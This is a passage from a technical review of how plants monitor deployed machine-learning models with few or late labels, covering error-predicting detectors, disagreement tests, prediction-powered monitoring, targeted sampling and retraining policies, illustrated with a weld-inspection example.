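A second model can learn to predict which inputs the main model gets wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use these predictions in place of true errors in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts. Their method tests for a rise in errors but doesn't estimate accuracy.

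They train the second model on labelled data that the main model hasn't seen. Its predictions needn't be precise, so they use them only to flag items whose predicted error is above a cut-off. Another cut-off defines which true errors count as large. They try many pairs of cut-offs, keep only those for which fewer than 20% of the flagged items really had small errors, and then choose the pair that catches the most large errors.

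Suppose the second model flagged 8% of the soft sensor's old slurry concentration estimates, made up of 6.5% with large errors and 1.5% flagged by mistake. Later it flags 20%. If mistaken flags still make up at most 1.5% of all estimates, at least 18.5% now have large errors. The test subtracts a margin for chance from this share, using an anytime-valid bound, and raises an alarm if the result is above an upper bound on the old 6.5% plus a tolerance. A stricter version compares the result with the old share of all large errors, including those the second model missed, but it detects far fewer shifts.

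The false-alarm guarantee depends on mistaken flags not becoming more common. If the plant starts to process ore on which the soft sensor works well but the second model predicts large errors, the test can raise a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments, although when it failed, the rate of mistaken flags often rose by less than one percentage point.

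The method suits soft sensors better than classifiers that output "sound" or "defective". If a second model flagged classifications as wrong and was right 80% of the time, the plant would do better to reverse those classifications than to count them as errors. For a classifier, engineers could instead monitor a graded error, such as the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome.

For their main experiment, Amoukou and colleagues used four public datasets on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They trained each main model with most examples of one group left out, then gradually brought that group back, which produced 7,273 shifts. The second models predicted errors poorly, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation. Even so, the method detected an average of 83% of the shifts that the same test detected with every true error available, and 11% of its alarms were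 false. With the average predicted error instead of the flags, the method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

The design favoured the method because the group was missing only from the main model's training data, so the second model could learn in advance where the errors would occur. But when a plant starts using a new alloy, it has no labelled examples of that alloy for either model.

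A test on US census data was harder. The researchers trained an income model for each state on 2014 data and applied each model to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 items after the shift began. When the method used average predicted errors, it detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

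### Measuring disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data don't constrain their predictions. If they disagree more than usual, the deployed model may be among those that are wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which is unrelated to the D3 detector described earlier.

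In D3M, the last layer of the neural network learns a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. Engineers can then draw many slightly different versions of the model without retraining it. They deploy the average model. Before deployment, they take a batch of past inputs, find the version that disagrees with the average model most often, and record how often it disagrees. They repeat this for many batches to learn what is normal. During use, they do the same with each batch of new inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, D3M raises an alarm when the disagreement is as high as in the top 10% of past batches. For example, if the largest disagreement was at most three welds out of 50 in 90% of past batches, six would trigger an alarm.

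During use, D3M needs little computation and neither labels nor the training data, so it could run on a small computer attached to a machine. But engineers have to build the model with the special last layer, or add one and train it, which could be a problem if the model is already certified.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of the test that can search all models with an acceptable error on the old data. They assume two classes and no change in P(Y|X). If no acceptable model disagrees with the deployed one more often than before, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks rapidly as the training data grow. If the maximum disagreement has risen, the test will almost certainly detect this with enough training data and new inputs. If a shift increases the disagreement of some models without raising the maximum, the test has little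 power, however many new inputs it receives. This case is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

These guarantees concern disagreement, which can rise without any loss of accuracy. Amoukou and colleagues illustrate this with a perfect classifier whose inputs move to a region without training data. The classifier is still always right, but other models that fit the old data disagree with it there, which causes a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which more disagreement implies lower accuracy, but no shift meets it. The condition requires the share of inputs on which two models disagree to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new input distributions, plus twice the model's error, and that share can't rise by more than the distance itself.

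The experiments compared D3M with several other methods on shifts known to reduce accuracy. The data were heart-disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of a standard photograph set, and tissue images from different hospitals. The table gives the share of shifts detected with batches of 10 and 50 inputs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, an earlier method, trains a new model to disagree on each batch. BBSD, from the 2018 work on label shift, tests for changes in the classifier's outputs.

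| Data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron | BBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue images | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| Tissue images | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M performed about as well as Detectron with much less computation, but its results were less consistent. On the heart data with 50 inputs, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs. The averages for D3M include only runs in which its false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%. Its temperature setting can push both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate towards 100%, so an operator would have to tune it carefully.

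The most relevant test for a plant is whether D3M avoids raising alarms over harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years. The patients' data changed but the model's accuracy hardly did. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that measure the distance between distributions raised many. The researchers also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with increasing proportions of older patients. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change.

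Other evidence on false alarms is less favourable to disagreement methods. Amoukou and colleagues compared their own method with Detectron on the health data. In 1,700 batches of 100 items collected before any shift began, Detectron raised 1,126 alarms and their method raised none. With the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. The comparison didn't include D3M. The hospital results suggest that D3M may do better than Detectron, but those results cover only one harmless change.

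### Known noise in place of labels

In some regression problems, the plant or network has a noisy measurement of the true value. If engineers know how large the noise is on average, they can subtract it and estimate the model's error. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, do this for neural networks that estimate how a radio channel alters a signal. Phones regularly transmit symbols that the receiver already knows, called pilots, and each pilot gives a noisy measurement of the channel. The researchers hide some of the pilots from the network, let it predict the channel at those points, and calculate

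estimated squared error = average (prediction − noisy measurement)² − noise variance

If the average squared difference is 0.15 and the noise variance is 0.10, the estimated squared error is 0.05. The subtraction works because noise that averages zero and is independent of the prediction adds only its variance to the average squared difference. Hiding the pilots from the model keeps their noise independent of its prediction. Scoring the network and a conventional method on pilots that both had already used wrongly favoured the conventional method in 39 of the 40 conditions where the network was better.

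This estimate can detect concept drift because the measurements contain information about the true outcome. They are in effect noisy labels, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply. In the simulations, the monitor raised alarms in 82% of the time windows where the squared error had risen by at least half, and in 9% of those where it had risen by at most a fifth. A monitor of the inputs raised alarms in 38% and 31% of these windows, respectively. Averaging over five windows improved the new monitor's figures to 96% and 8%.

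The estimate depends on an accurate noise figure. When Darabi and colleagues assumed a noise level about 20% too low, the smallest detectable rise in squared error went from 1.2 times the original level to 2.0 times. When the assumed noise was 50% too low, it was more than three times the original level. A large enough overestimate of the noise prevented detection. More accurate channel estimates didn't guarantee better reception. In one simulation, the receiver failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks when it chose between the network and the conventional method by estimated error, compared with 16% to 17% when it always used the conventional method. All the evidence comes from simulations.

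A plant might apply the same formula to a soft sensor if it has a cheap, imprecise gauge for the same quantity. The gauge must not be one of the soft sensor's inputs, and its errors must average zero. If the gauge's zero point drifts, the formula will attribute the resulting error to the soft sensor.

### What to verify before trusting an estimate

Before relying on any of these estimates, an operator should test the method on past periods for which the labels eventually arrived, using the batch sizes planned for daily use. The periods must include real losses of accuracy. A method that assumes accuracy never changes will look excellent on periods without such losses, so the operator should also check that the estimate beats that assumption. For methods that only raise alarms, the test should include harmless changes, such as new products and seasons, because a low false-alarm rate on unchanged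 data is weak evidence that the method will ignore them.

Each method's assumption also needs its own check. Confidence-based estimates need a calibration check on recent labelled data, especially among confident predictions. Label-shift correction needs new measurements of the miss and false-flag rates after any change to materials or equipment. An error-predicting model needs a check on whether its mistaken flags have become more common, and noisy measurements need an independent check of the noise.

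These checks can require as many labels as the estimate was meant to save. In the weld plant, about 0.5% of the welds the original classifier passes are expected to be defective. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a doubling to 1% would take about 1,570 labelled welds, or a month of cutting.

A successful check also applies only to the conditions in which the operator made it, and the next batch of steel may be different. The plant should therefore keep cutting open random welds and comparing the results with the estimates for the same days. If the labels show clearly more errors than estimated, the assumption has failed, and the engineers should rely on the labels. A sudden rise in the estimate is a good reason to cut open more welds, but the plant should not cut open fewer just because the estimate is low.

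## Where should a small labelling budget be spent?

A plant that can label only a few items should choose most of them at random, because a random sample measures the error rate without any assumption about where the errors are. But random sampling can take a long time to reveal a fault that affects only one machine or product. Several methods are designed to find such faults sooner, either by getting more information from each random label or by choosing items less randomly.

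The weld plant cuts open 50 welds a day, two or three from each of its 20 machines. When one machine's error rate jumped from 1% to 21% in the earlier example, the plant-wide rate rose only to 2%, which took 16 days to detect. The plant can find the fault sooner with the same labels by counting errors separately for each machine. Each machine has 17 or 18 welds checked per week. If the plant raises an alarm when any machine reaches three errors in a week, it has about a 74% chance of detecting the fault within a week. With all machines healthy, it would have a false alarm in little more than 1% of weeks.

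This method, called stratified sampling, works only for groups the engineers thought of in advance. If the machine fails on just one of ten products, the plant gets fewer than two relevant labels a week.

### Adding an automatic judge

Some plants have a second model that can check every item but makes mistakes of its own. In the weld plant, this might be a larger model that analyses the full resistance curve. Whenever the two models disagree, the classifier's prediction counts as an error.

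Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses a few true labels to correct the judge:

estimated error rate = judged error rate on unlabelled items + (true error rate − judged error rate) on labelled items

Suppose the judge finds errors on 2.0% of the 70,000 welds made in one week. Among the 350 that the plant cuts open, the judge finds 8 errors, but the true number is 11. The estimate is

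2.0% + (11 − 8)/350 = 2.0% + 0.86% = 2.86%

The labels alone give 11/350, or 3.14%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge found errors on 2.3% of the labelled welds but only 2.0% of all welds, which suggests the sample contained slightly more errors than usual by chance.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the labelled welds are a random sample of the week's production. The judged error rate then has the same expected value on labelled and unlabelled welds. The formula adds it once and subtracts it once, so the two terms cancel on average and leave the true error rate. With the cracked steel, the judge would miss the cracks, but the cut welds would reveal them and the correction would grow.

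A poor judge makes the estimate less precise. If 7 of the 8 errors the judge flags are real, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.93 for the labels alone. The plant would need about 740 labels to match that precision without the judge. If only 3 of the 8 are real, the estimate is still 2.86%, but its standard deviation is 1.03 points, so the engineers would do better to use the labels alone.

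PPRM therefore gives the judge a weight η:

estimate = true error rate on labelled items + η × (judged error rate on unlabelled items − judged error rate on labelled items)

With η = 0, only the labels count, and η = 1 gives the original formula. For n labelled and N unlabelled items, the most precise estimate comes from

η = Cov(true error, judged error) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judged error)]

This is about 0.86 for the good judge and 0.35 for the poor one. When unlabelled items are plentiful, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between true and judged errors, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only a quarter. Zhang and colleagues calculate η from earlier data because a weight that depends on the current labels could bias the estimate.

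PPRM uses these estimates in the anytime-valid test for harmful shifts described earlier. A more precise estimate doesn't always lead to an earlier alarm, because the bound must also allow for a wider range of values. A loss lies between 0 and 1, but the corrected estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η. In a simplified case, Zhang and colleagues show that PPRM is faster only if the gain in precision outweighs the effect of this wider range.

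The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled items at each step and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In an image task, noise gradually made the pictures harder to classify, and the running risk passed its limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only the labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm. When the deployed model served as its own judge and the loss was graded by its confidence, the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 790, respectively.

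In another experiment, a small language model answered exam questions that became harder. The running risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. Across five judges, the average alarm ranged from step 450 with the strongest judge to step 509 with the weakest.

These gains are modest, probably in part because the running average itself responds slowly. PPRM shortened the delay after the risk passed the limit by 12% to 20%. The experiments didn't include errors as rare as those in weld inspection.

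### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if the labelled items are drawn at random from the same production as the unlabelled ones. Labels from rejected welds alone would correct the judge only on rejected welds.

Late labels cause a similar problem. Suppose the engineers add last week's correction to this week's judged error rate, and the steel started to crack this week. The judged rate is still 2.0% and the old correction is still 0.86 points, so the estimate stays at 2.86% while the true rate rises by two points. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe this kind of mismatch as the most common way users violate the method's assumptions, typically by using labels collected earlier. The engineers can avoid it by comparing each label with the judge's results for the same day's production. The estimate is then valid, but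 it describes the plant three days ago.

Zhang and colleagues also consider labels that arrive only at intervals, such as every tenth step. Between labels, their method relies on the judge's flags. Like the label-free tests for harmful shifts, it then needs an assumption about how often the flags are wrong, so its guarantee is no longer free of assumptions.

Merad and colleagues built a version of PPRM into GLIDE, a software library for evaluating generative AI. GLIDE's monitor applies the same kind of test to batches of data. In simulations with 50 labels and 450 judged items per batch, it detected more shifts, and sooner, than a monitor that used only the labels. But its guarantee is approximate, and the recommended minimum of 50 labels per batch is too low for the weld plant. At an error rate of 1%, about 60% of batches would have no errors among their 50 labelled items.

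In a test on 568 conversations with AI agents, a language model judged about 65.5% unsafe, while experts judged 52.5% unsafe. Combining the model's verdicts with 100 expert labels gave an estimate as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would have given alone. Stratifying the sample by type of application worked at least as well as concentrating on conversations the model was unsure about. This is encouraging for plants, which could stratify by machine because they usually know which one made each part.

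### Looking again where errors were large

Pyeon and colleagues designed the Probabilistic Adaptive Sampling Strategy (PASS) to find local concept drift. It divides each round's labels between revisiting regions where the model recently made large errors and exploring under-sampled regions.

To revisit, PASS picks an earlier labelled item with a probability proportional to its squared error, so it is four times as likely to pick an item with an error of 4 as one with an error of 2. It then requests a label for a new input a small random distance from that item. To explore, it divides the range of each input variable into bins to form a grid of cells. It proposes cells at random and is more likely to accept those it hasn't visited for a long time, so it never abandons any cell permanently.

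The resulting errors go into EWMA charts like those described earlier. One chart tracks the average of the largest errors in each round, because a plain average would hide a few large errors among many small ones. Another tracks the spread of the errors, which grows when some labels come from a faulty region and others don't. Both respond only to increases. An operator can use either chart or both, but using both requires stricter limits to keep the same false-alarm rate.

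The simulations used four mathematical functions with two to eight inputs and 20 labels per round. Pyeon and colleagues shifted the outcomes in 1% to 3% of the input space and set the charts to average 200 rounds between false alarms. For a sudden shift in 1% of the space, the detection delay was 39% shorter on average with PASS than with random sampling. Spending 20% or 50% of the labels on exploration generally worked better than spending 80%.

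With 20% exploration, PASS took an average of 16 to 19 rounds, or roughly 310 to 380 labels, to detect a shift three times as large as the noise. A shift as large as the noise took 105 to 120 rounds. Since a healthy process gives a false alarm every 200 rounds on average, an alarm is only weak evidence of such a small shift.

Pyeon and colleagues also applied PASS to the UK electricity market. They used 2020 prices as the baseline and monitored 2022, when the energy crisis weakened the usual link between more solar power and lower prices. Using prices for only eight of the 48 half-hour periods each day, PASS detected a change around 9 March and another in August, much as a chart with all 48 prices did. Random sampling with eight prices missed the March change. In the ten days before each alarm, PASS had concentrated its labels around 16:00 to 17:00, when prices had risen most. This is a single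 case with no independent record of when the drift began, so agreement with the full chart is the best available evidence that the alarms were right.

PASS assumes that the operator can get a label for any input the method proposes. This is realistic for someone buying electricity data or a laboratory that can run any trial. A factory can test only what it has made, so the weld plant could cut open the weld closest to each proposed input, but it can't check a product that isn't in production. The number of grid cells also grows quickly with the number of inputs. In the simulation with eight inputs, four bins per input gave 65,536 cells, so a plant would do better to use a few meaningful groups, such as machines and products.

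A simple version of revisiting would suit the weld plant. When an error turns up on one machine, the engineers could cut open 25 more of its welds. If the machine's error rate is 21%, they should find about five errors. If it is 1%, there is a 78% chance they will find none.

### How targeted labels distort the error rate

Labels for cases chosen because they look suspicious can't be averaged as if they came from a random sample. Suppose the weld classifier has low confidence on 500 of each day's 10,000 welds, these 500 contain 60 of its 100 errors, and the plant uses half its labels on them.

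| | Doubtful welds | Other welds |
|---|---|---|
| Welds a day | 500 | 9,500 |
| Errors a day | 60 | 40 |
| Labels a day | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of selection | 5% | 0.26% |
| Weight of each label | 20 | 380 |

In four weeks, the plant should find about 84 errors among 700 doubtful welds and three among 700 others. Dividing all the errors by all the welds checked gives 87/1,400, or 6.2%, which is six times the true error rate.

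Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. It divides each labelled item's error eᵢ, which is 1 or 0, by the item's probability of selection πᵢ, then adds up the results and divides by the total number of items N:

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ

A doubtful weld has a one in 20 chance of selection, so each one in the sample represents 20. The estimate for the four weeks is (84 × 20 + 3 × 380)/280,000, or 1.0%. The same weights can be used to correct a prediction-powered estimate, which GLIDE supports.

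The engineers must know every weld's selection probability, and none may be zero. If the plant never cuts open welds that the classifier passes with high confidence, weighting can't recover the errors among them. If an inspector picks welds because they look odd, their selection probabilities are unknown, so the engineers should investigate those welds but leave them out of the estimate. PASS doesn't weight its samples. Its alarms work without weighting because Pyeon and colleagues set the control limits using the same sampling rule, but the average error in a PASS sample would overstate the model's risk.

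Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate can be less precise than one from a random sample if the errors are not where the engineers expect them. With half the labels on doubtful welds, the four-week estimate has a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, slightly better than the 0.27 for a random sample. If the cracked steel then adds 200 errors a day among the other welds, the standard deviation rises to 0.57 with targeting and 0.46 with random sampling.

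Neyman allocation gives a better split by assigning labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. The weld plant would use only about ten of its 50 daily labels on doubtful welds. The estimate's standard deviation would then be 0.21 points in normal production and 0.46 with the cracked steel, the same as for a random sample. In practice, the engineers would have to guess the standard deviations from old labels or from the judge's results.

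### Waiting for a cheap alarm

A plant could also save its labels until something looks wrong. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) proposed an early version of this idea, in which a test runs without labels and labels are used only to confirm its alarms. One of the paper's detectors tracks the classifier's average uncertainty. When it rises, the detector requests labels for equal numbers of items from before and after the suspected change. It trains a classifier on the items from one side of the change, tests it on those from the other, and compares the error with the errors it gets when the items are randomly shuffled. If shuffling makes little difference, it dismisses the alarm.

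On seven of eight artificial datasets, this detector used labels for 13% to 35% of the items. Its alarms were more precise than those of the Drift Detection Method, which had every label. On the eighth, P(Y|X) changed but the input distribution did not. The detector requested no labels and missed every change, whereas the Drift Detection Method found nearly all of them.

The label requirement is also far beyond the weld plant's budget, since 13% of its production is 1,300 welds a day. The plant would have to keep old parts because half of the requested labels are for items made before the alarm. Cao describes a related approach that uses evidence of drift to decide how many items to label but still selects them uniformly at random, which keeps the estimate for the sampled period unbiased. This approach still needs a minimum number of labels when nothing looks wrong, or it would miss the cracked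 steel.

### One label for each cluster

CDSeer, which Pham and colleagues developed, requests a few labels regularly without waiting for an alarm. It groups the latest 1,000 items into clusters of similar inputs and selects one item from each for an expert to label. The expert can swap an item for another from the same cluster that is easier to label. CDSeer keeps the 15 most recent labels, spreads them to similar unlabelled items, and trains an "inspector" model on the result. It raises an alarm when the predictions of the inspector and the deployed model start to differ more often.

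The table compares CDSeer with ECHO, which requests labels when its classifier has low confidence, and with the Page–Hinkley test, which is related to the CUSUM chart and used every label. The router data come from a telecoms network where equipment upgrades caused two concept drifts. SEA and Sine are artificial datasets.

| Data | Method | Items labelled | Alarms that were correct | Drifts detected |
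|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Router | ECHO | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Router | CDSeer | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| SEA | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SEA | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| SEA | CDSeer | 0.6% | 61.5% | 80% |
| Sine | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Sine | ECHO | 0.03% | 100% | 50% |
| Sine | CDSeer | 0.6% | 48.1% | 80% |

In all three datasets, P(Y|X) changed without input drift, so even a few labels let CDSeer detect changes that an input test would miss. On the router data, CDSeer made 80 requests in a month, each for several labels, compared with 22,459 for ECHO. Three public datasets had no known drift dates, so Pham and colleagues used the Page–Hinkley alarms as the reference. Only 15% to 30% of CDSeer's alarms were correct by that uncertain standard.

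The weld plant can label 0.5% of its welds, which is close to what CDSeer needs. But if 2% of welds are defective, a random sample of 15 welds will contain no defective ones 74% of the time, and the inspector would then classify every weld as sound. Clustering helps only if defective welds have distinctive readings. Cracked welds have the same readings as sound ones, so CDSeer would probably spread the label "sound" to them. CDSeer is better suited to processes where similar inputs nearly always have the same outcome.

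### Which design suits which plant?

For a plant like the weld plant, where errors are rare and any finished part can be tested, a sensible split is 40 random labels a day, spread evenly over the machines, and ten for following up suspicious results. Collecting the 236 random labels needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% would then take six days, only one more than if all 50 daily labels were random.

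Visual inspection is a good candidate for prediction-powered monitoring because a larger model can examine every photograph and may agree closely with human inspectors. The plant should first measure that agreement on a few hundred labelled parts. The larger model will add little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model being monitored.

PASS fits processes where engineers can choose what to test, such as a pilot plant or a soft sensor whose laboratory can take extra samples in a particular operating mode. CDSeer may suit a plant whose experts prefer to label a few items in one session and whose inputs largely determine the outcome. Both still need a small random sample to measure the overall error rate. Alarm-triggered labelling makes sense for plants that can quickly test more parts, but only in addition to regular sampling.

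None of these designs solves the problem of censored labels in failure prediction. If a crew repairs every machine that the model flags, those machines have a selection probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for that.

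## When and how should a model be retrained if labels are few or late?

A plant should retrain a model when the errors it expects to avoid would cost more than the labels, training and approval. The inputs must also still contain enough information to predict the outcome. Retraining would not help with the cracked steel, because cracked welds have the same readings as sound ones and no classifier trained on those readings could tell them apart. The plant would have to stop using the steel or add a test that finds cracks.

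Suppose instead that the weld plant fits electrodes made of a new alloy. The relation between resistance and joint quality changes, and the classifier's error rate jumps from 1% to 3%. The readings still separate sound welds from defective ones, so a classifier trained on new data could bring the rate back to 1%.

### The cost of waiting

Let p be the probability that the harmful shift is real, G the daily loss that a good replacement would avoid, and C the cost of extra labels, training and approval. If the new conditions will last another H days and the replacement takes D days to arrive, retraining pays when

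p × G × (H − D) > C

The old classifier now makes 300 wrong predictions a day instead of 100. If each costs €10 on average, G is €2,000. Suppose C is €40,000, D is 16 days and the engineers are certain of the shift. Retraining then pays only if the plant will use the new alloy for more than 36 more days.

Engineers are rarely certain. The earlier alarm rule, six or more errors among 250 welds, detects this shift 76% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 4%. If a harmful shift happens in one five-day period out of ten, about 68% of alarms are right. Waiting w days for better evidence costs G × w if the shift is real and saves C if it isn't, so waiting pays when

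(1 − p) × C > p × G × w

When the alarm sounds, the results for the last three days' welds have not yet arrived. If those results would be conclusive, waiting for them is the better choice as long as p is below 87%. With p at 68%, the engineers should wait unless they find other evidence, such as a maintenance log showing that the new electrodes were installed just before the errors rose.

H is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. An average cost per error can also mislead, because missing a defect may cost far more than scrapping a sound weld. A plant where a missed defect could injure someone should estimate the two costs separately.

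### Schedule, alarm or estimated cost?

Retraining on a schedule needs no detector, and it eventually corrects even changes that don't affect the inputs, provided the plant keeps collecting labels. But it wastes money when nothing has changed and leaves a sudden shift uncorrected until the next scheduled date. Retraining on an alarm avoids some of that waste but doesn't correct changes the detector misses. A cost rule like the one above can prevent retraining that isn't worthwhile, if the estimates are roughly right.

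In *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining after label-free drift alarms. Their models predicted hard-disk failures in data from Backblaze and computing-job failures at Google and Alibaba. The alarms came from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on all the inputs, on a few principal components (combinations of the inputs), or on only the inputs that mattered most to the model. If there was no alarm, the operator didn't retrain and needed no labels for that period. The table gives each model's AUC for ranking failures above non-failures, with the share of labels used in brackets.

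| Retraining rule | Backblaze | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Every period | 0.96 (100%) | 0.83 (100%) | 0.62 (100%) |
| Alarm, all inputs | 0.96 (100%) | 0.83 (87%) | 0.58 (0%) |
| Alarm, principal components | 0.96 (95%) | 0.83 (89%) | 0.60 (20%) |
| Alarm, most important inputs | 0.95 (72%) | 0.81 (84%) | 0.61 (35%) |

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues conclude that label-free drift detectors reduce labelling costs without compromising accuracy. This is strictly true only for the smaller savings, which were 5% of the labels on Backblaze and up to 13% on Google. On Alibaba, one detector saved 80% of the labels but lost half of the improvement from regular retraining. Another never raised an alarm on Alibaba, although it had identified 66% of the drifts in a separate test. The researchers make the seemingly wise recommendation that operators run a trial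 period to compare each detector with regular retraining and with no retraining.

Time series may be harder. *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift* (Poenaru-Olaru, 2026), a thesis that also covers anomaly detection and capacity forecasting for computer systems, reports that models retrained in response to alarms were sometimes less accurate than models retrained on a schedule.

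Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious policy, which retrains the model only if a detector raises an alarm, enough labels have arrived and the model has measurably deteriorated. If there is evidence of drift but the other conditions aren't met, the policy alerts a person. They scored each policy on eight real data streams and five with artificial changes, counting correct predictions and subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and returns to an earlier model.

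When retraining cost little, policies that retrained often did best. At higher costs, the cautious policy beat alarm-triggered retraining, scheduled retraining and no response on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs. It had mixed results against a policy that took the cost of retraining into account. It also sometimes did meaningfully worse than simpler policies, contrary to the researchers' prediction. However, it retrained before any real change had begun only one-eighth to one-third as often as alarm-triggered retraining did. That may matter more to a plant that needs formal approval for every new model than the benchmark's scoring reflects.

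### How delay changes the best plan

A replacement model can arrive too late to be useful. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* (Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues) studies a model that helps the bank BGL BNP Paribas accept or refuse transactions. Labels arrive after about ten days, and checking and deploying a new model takes another 28 days. The paper compares 16 kinds of retraining schedule and detector on 1.09 million transactions spanning 5.6 years.

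The best plan with no delay reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.5909, and the best with the real delays reached 0.5871. At the bank, a change of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so this difference of 0.0038 represents more than 1,000. Evaluations that ignored the delays overstated how well retraining countered the drift by up to 39.86%.

The delays also changed the best-performing method from the Page–Hinkley test to HDDM-W, another detector that tracks errors. HDDM-W outperformed the best fixed schedule with 32 retrainings instead of 136. But for budgets of up to seven retrainings, a fixed schedule worked best. A plant that can approve only a few retrainings may therefore lose little by doing them on set dates.

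Simonetto and colleagues then applied the same delays to a public dataset on electricity prices, where no retraining plan beat leaving the original model alone. H in the cost rule was probably often shorter than D, so conditions had changed again before the replacement arrived. When they shortened the total delay to ten days, retraining helped only if it was done at least 12 times.

In these experiments, every item eventually received a label. A plant that labels 0.5% of its output would also have to wait until it had enough new labels to train on.

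### Choosing the data and the parameters

The simplest way to update a model is to retrain it on a recent window of data. At the bank, with the delays, a window of the last 400,000 transactions gave an average coefficient of 0.5857. Using all the data lowered it slightly, to 0.5841, and using only the last 50,000 transactions lowered it more, to 0.5723. At the weld plant, a one-month window would contain 1,500 labels but only about 30 defective welds.

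Engineers can instead keep all the data and give older labels less weight. With a half-life of 30 days, a label from a month ago counts half as much as a new one. The weld plant's labels then have a total weight of about 2,200, of which defective welds contribute 44. After ten days with the new electrodes, labels from those electrodes make up only 21% of the total weight. A half-life of ten days raises their share to 50%, so the model adapts faster. But it also leaves less data to learn from, because the total weight falls to about 750, of which defective welds contribute 15.

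Engineers can also retrain only some of a neural network's layers. The early layers turn raw signals into general features, and the last layers turn those features into a prediction. Retraining just the last layers changes fewer parameters, so it usually needs fewer labels. This works if the old features still capture what matters under the new conditions.

*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) introduces GRAPE, a model for semiconductor plants that estimates wafer measurements from process data, a task called virtual metrology. GRAPE keeps its main network fixed and adjusts two small add-on modules after each wafer. On two real datasets, it had the best average rank among the methods tested. This approach suits plants that can measure wafers often, but the weld plant finds only one defective weld a day in its random sample.

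### Forgetting, and what to replay

A model retrained only on new data can become less accurate under older conditions. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) calls this catastrophic forgetting. For example, if the weld plant retrains its classifier only on welds from a month of thick sheets, the classifier may do badly when thin sheets return. A test on that month's welds wouldn't reveal the problem.

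The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier conditions into the new training data. *Towards a Deep Learning-based Online Quality Prediction System for Welding Processes* (2023), which concerns arc welding, describes methods that keep these examples in a fixed-size memory. The 2026 work on regression extends a method that generates representative prototypes instead. Generating prototypes is harder for a soft sensor than for a classifier, because a continuous outcome has no classes to organise them around.

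After a change in P(Y|X), replay can also pull the model back towards the old relation, because the stored labels for the affected product still describe it. The weld plant should replay welds from machines that still use the old electrodes, but leave out or give little weight to welds made with the old electrodes on machines that have since switched to the new ones. It can do this only if it records which electrodes made each weld.

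*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection, measures forgetting as new products and camera conditions arrive. Results depended on both the detector and the order of the changes. An operator who tests an update method on products in one past order should therefore test it on other orders too.

### How pseudo-labels entrench an error

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used for training as if it were the true outcome. It needs no manual labeling and is available immediately, so it is tempting when true labels are scarce. Training on pseudo-labels can help under covariate shift if the model is still accurate on the new inputs, but after concept drift it trains the model on its own mistakes.

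Suppose the plant makes 100 welds a day with a particular resistance reading. Before it changed electrodes, 5% of them were defective, and now 80% are. The old classifier still gives each weld a 5% chance of being defective and passes it, so the pseudo-label is always "sound". In ten days, the plant makes 1,000 such welds, cuts open about five, and finds four defective.

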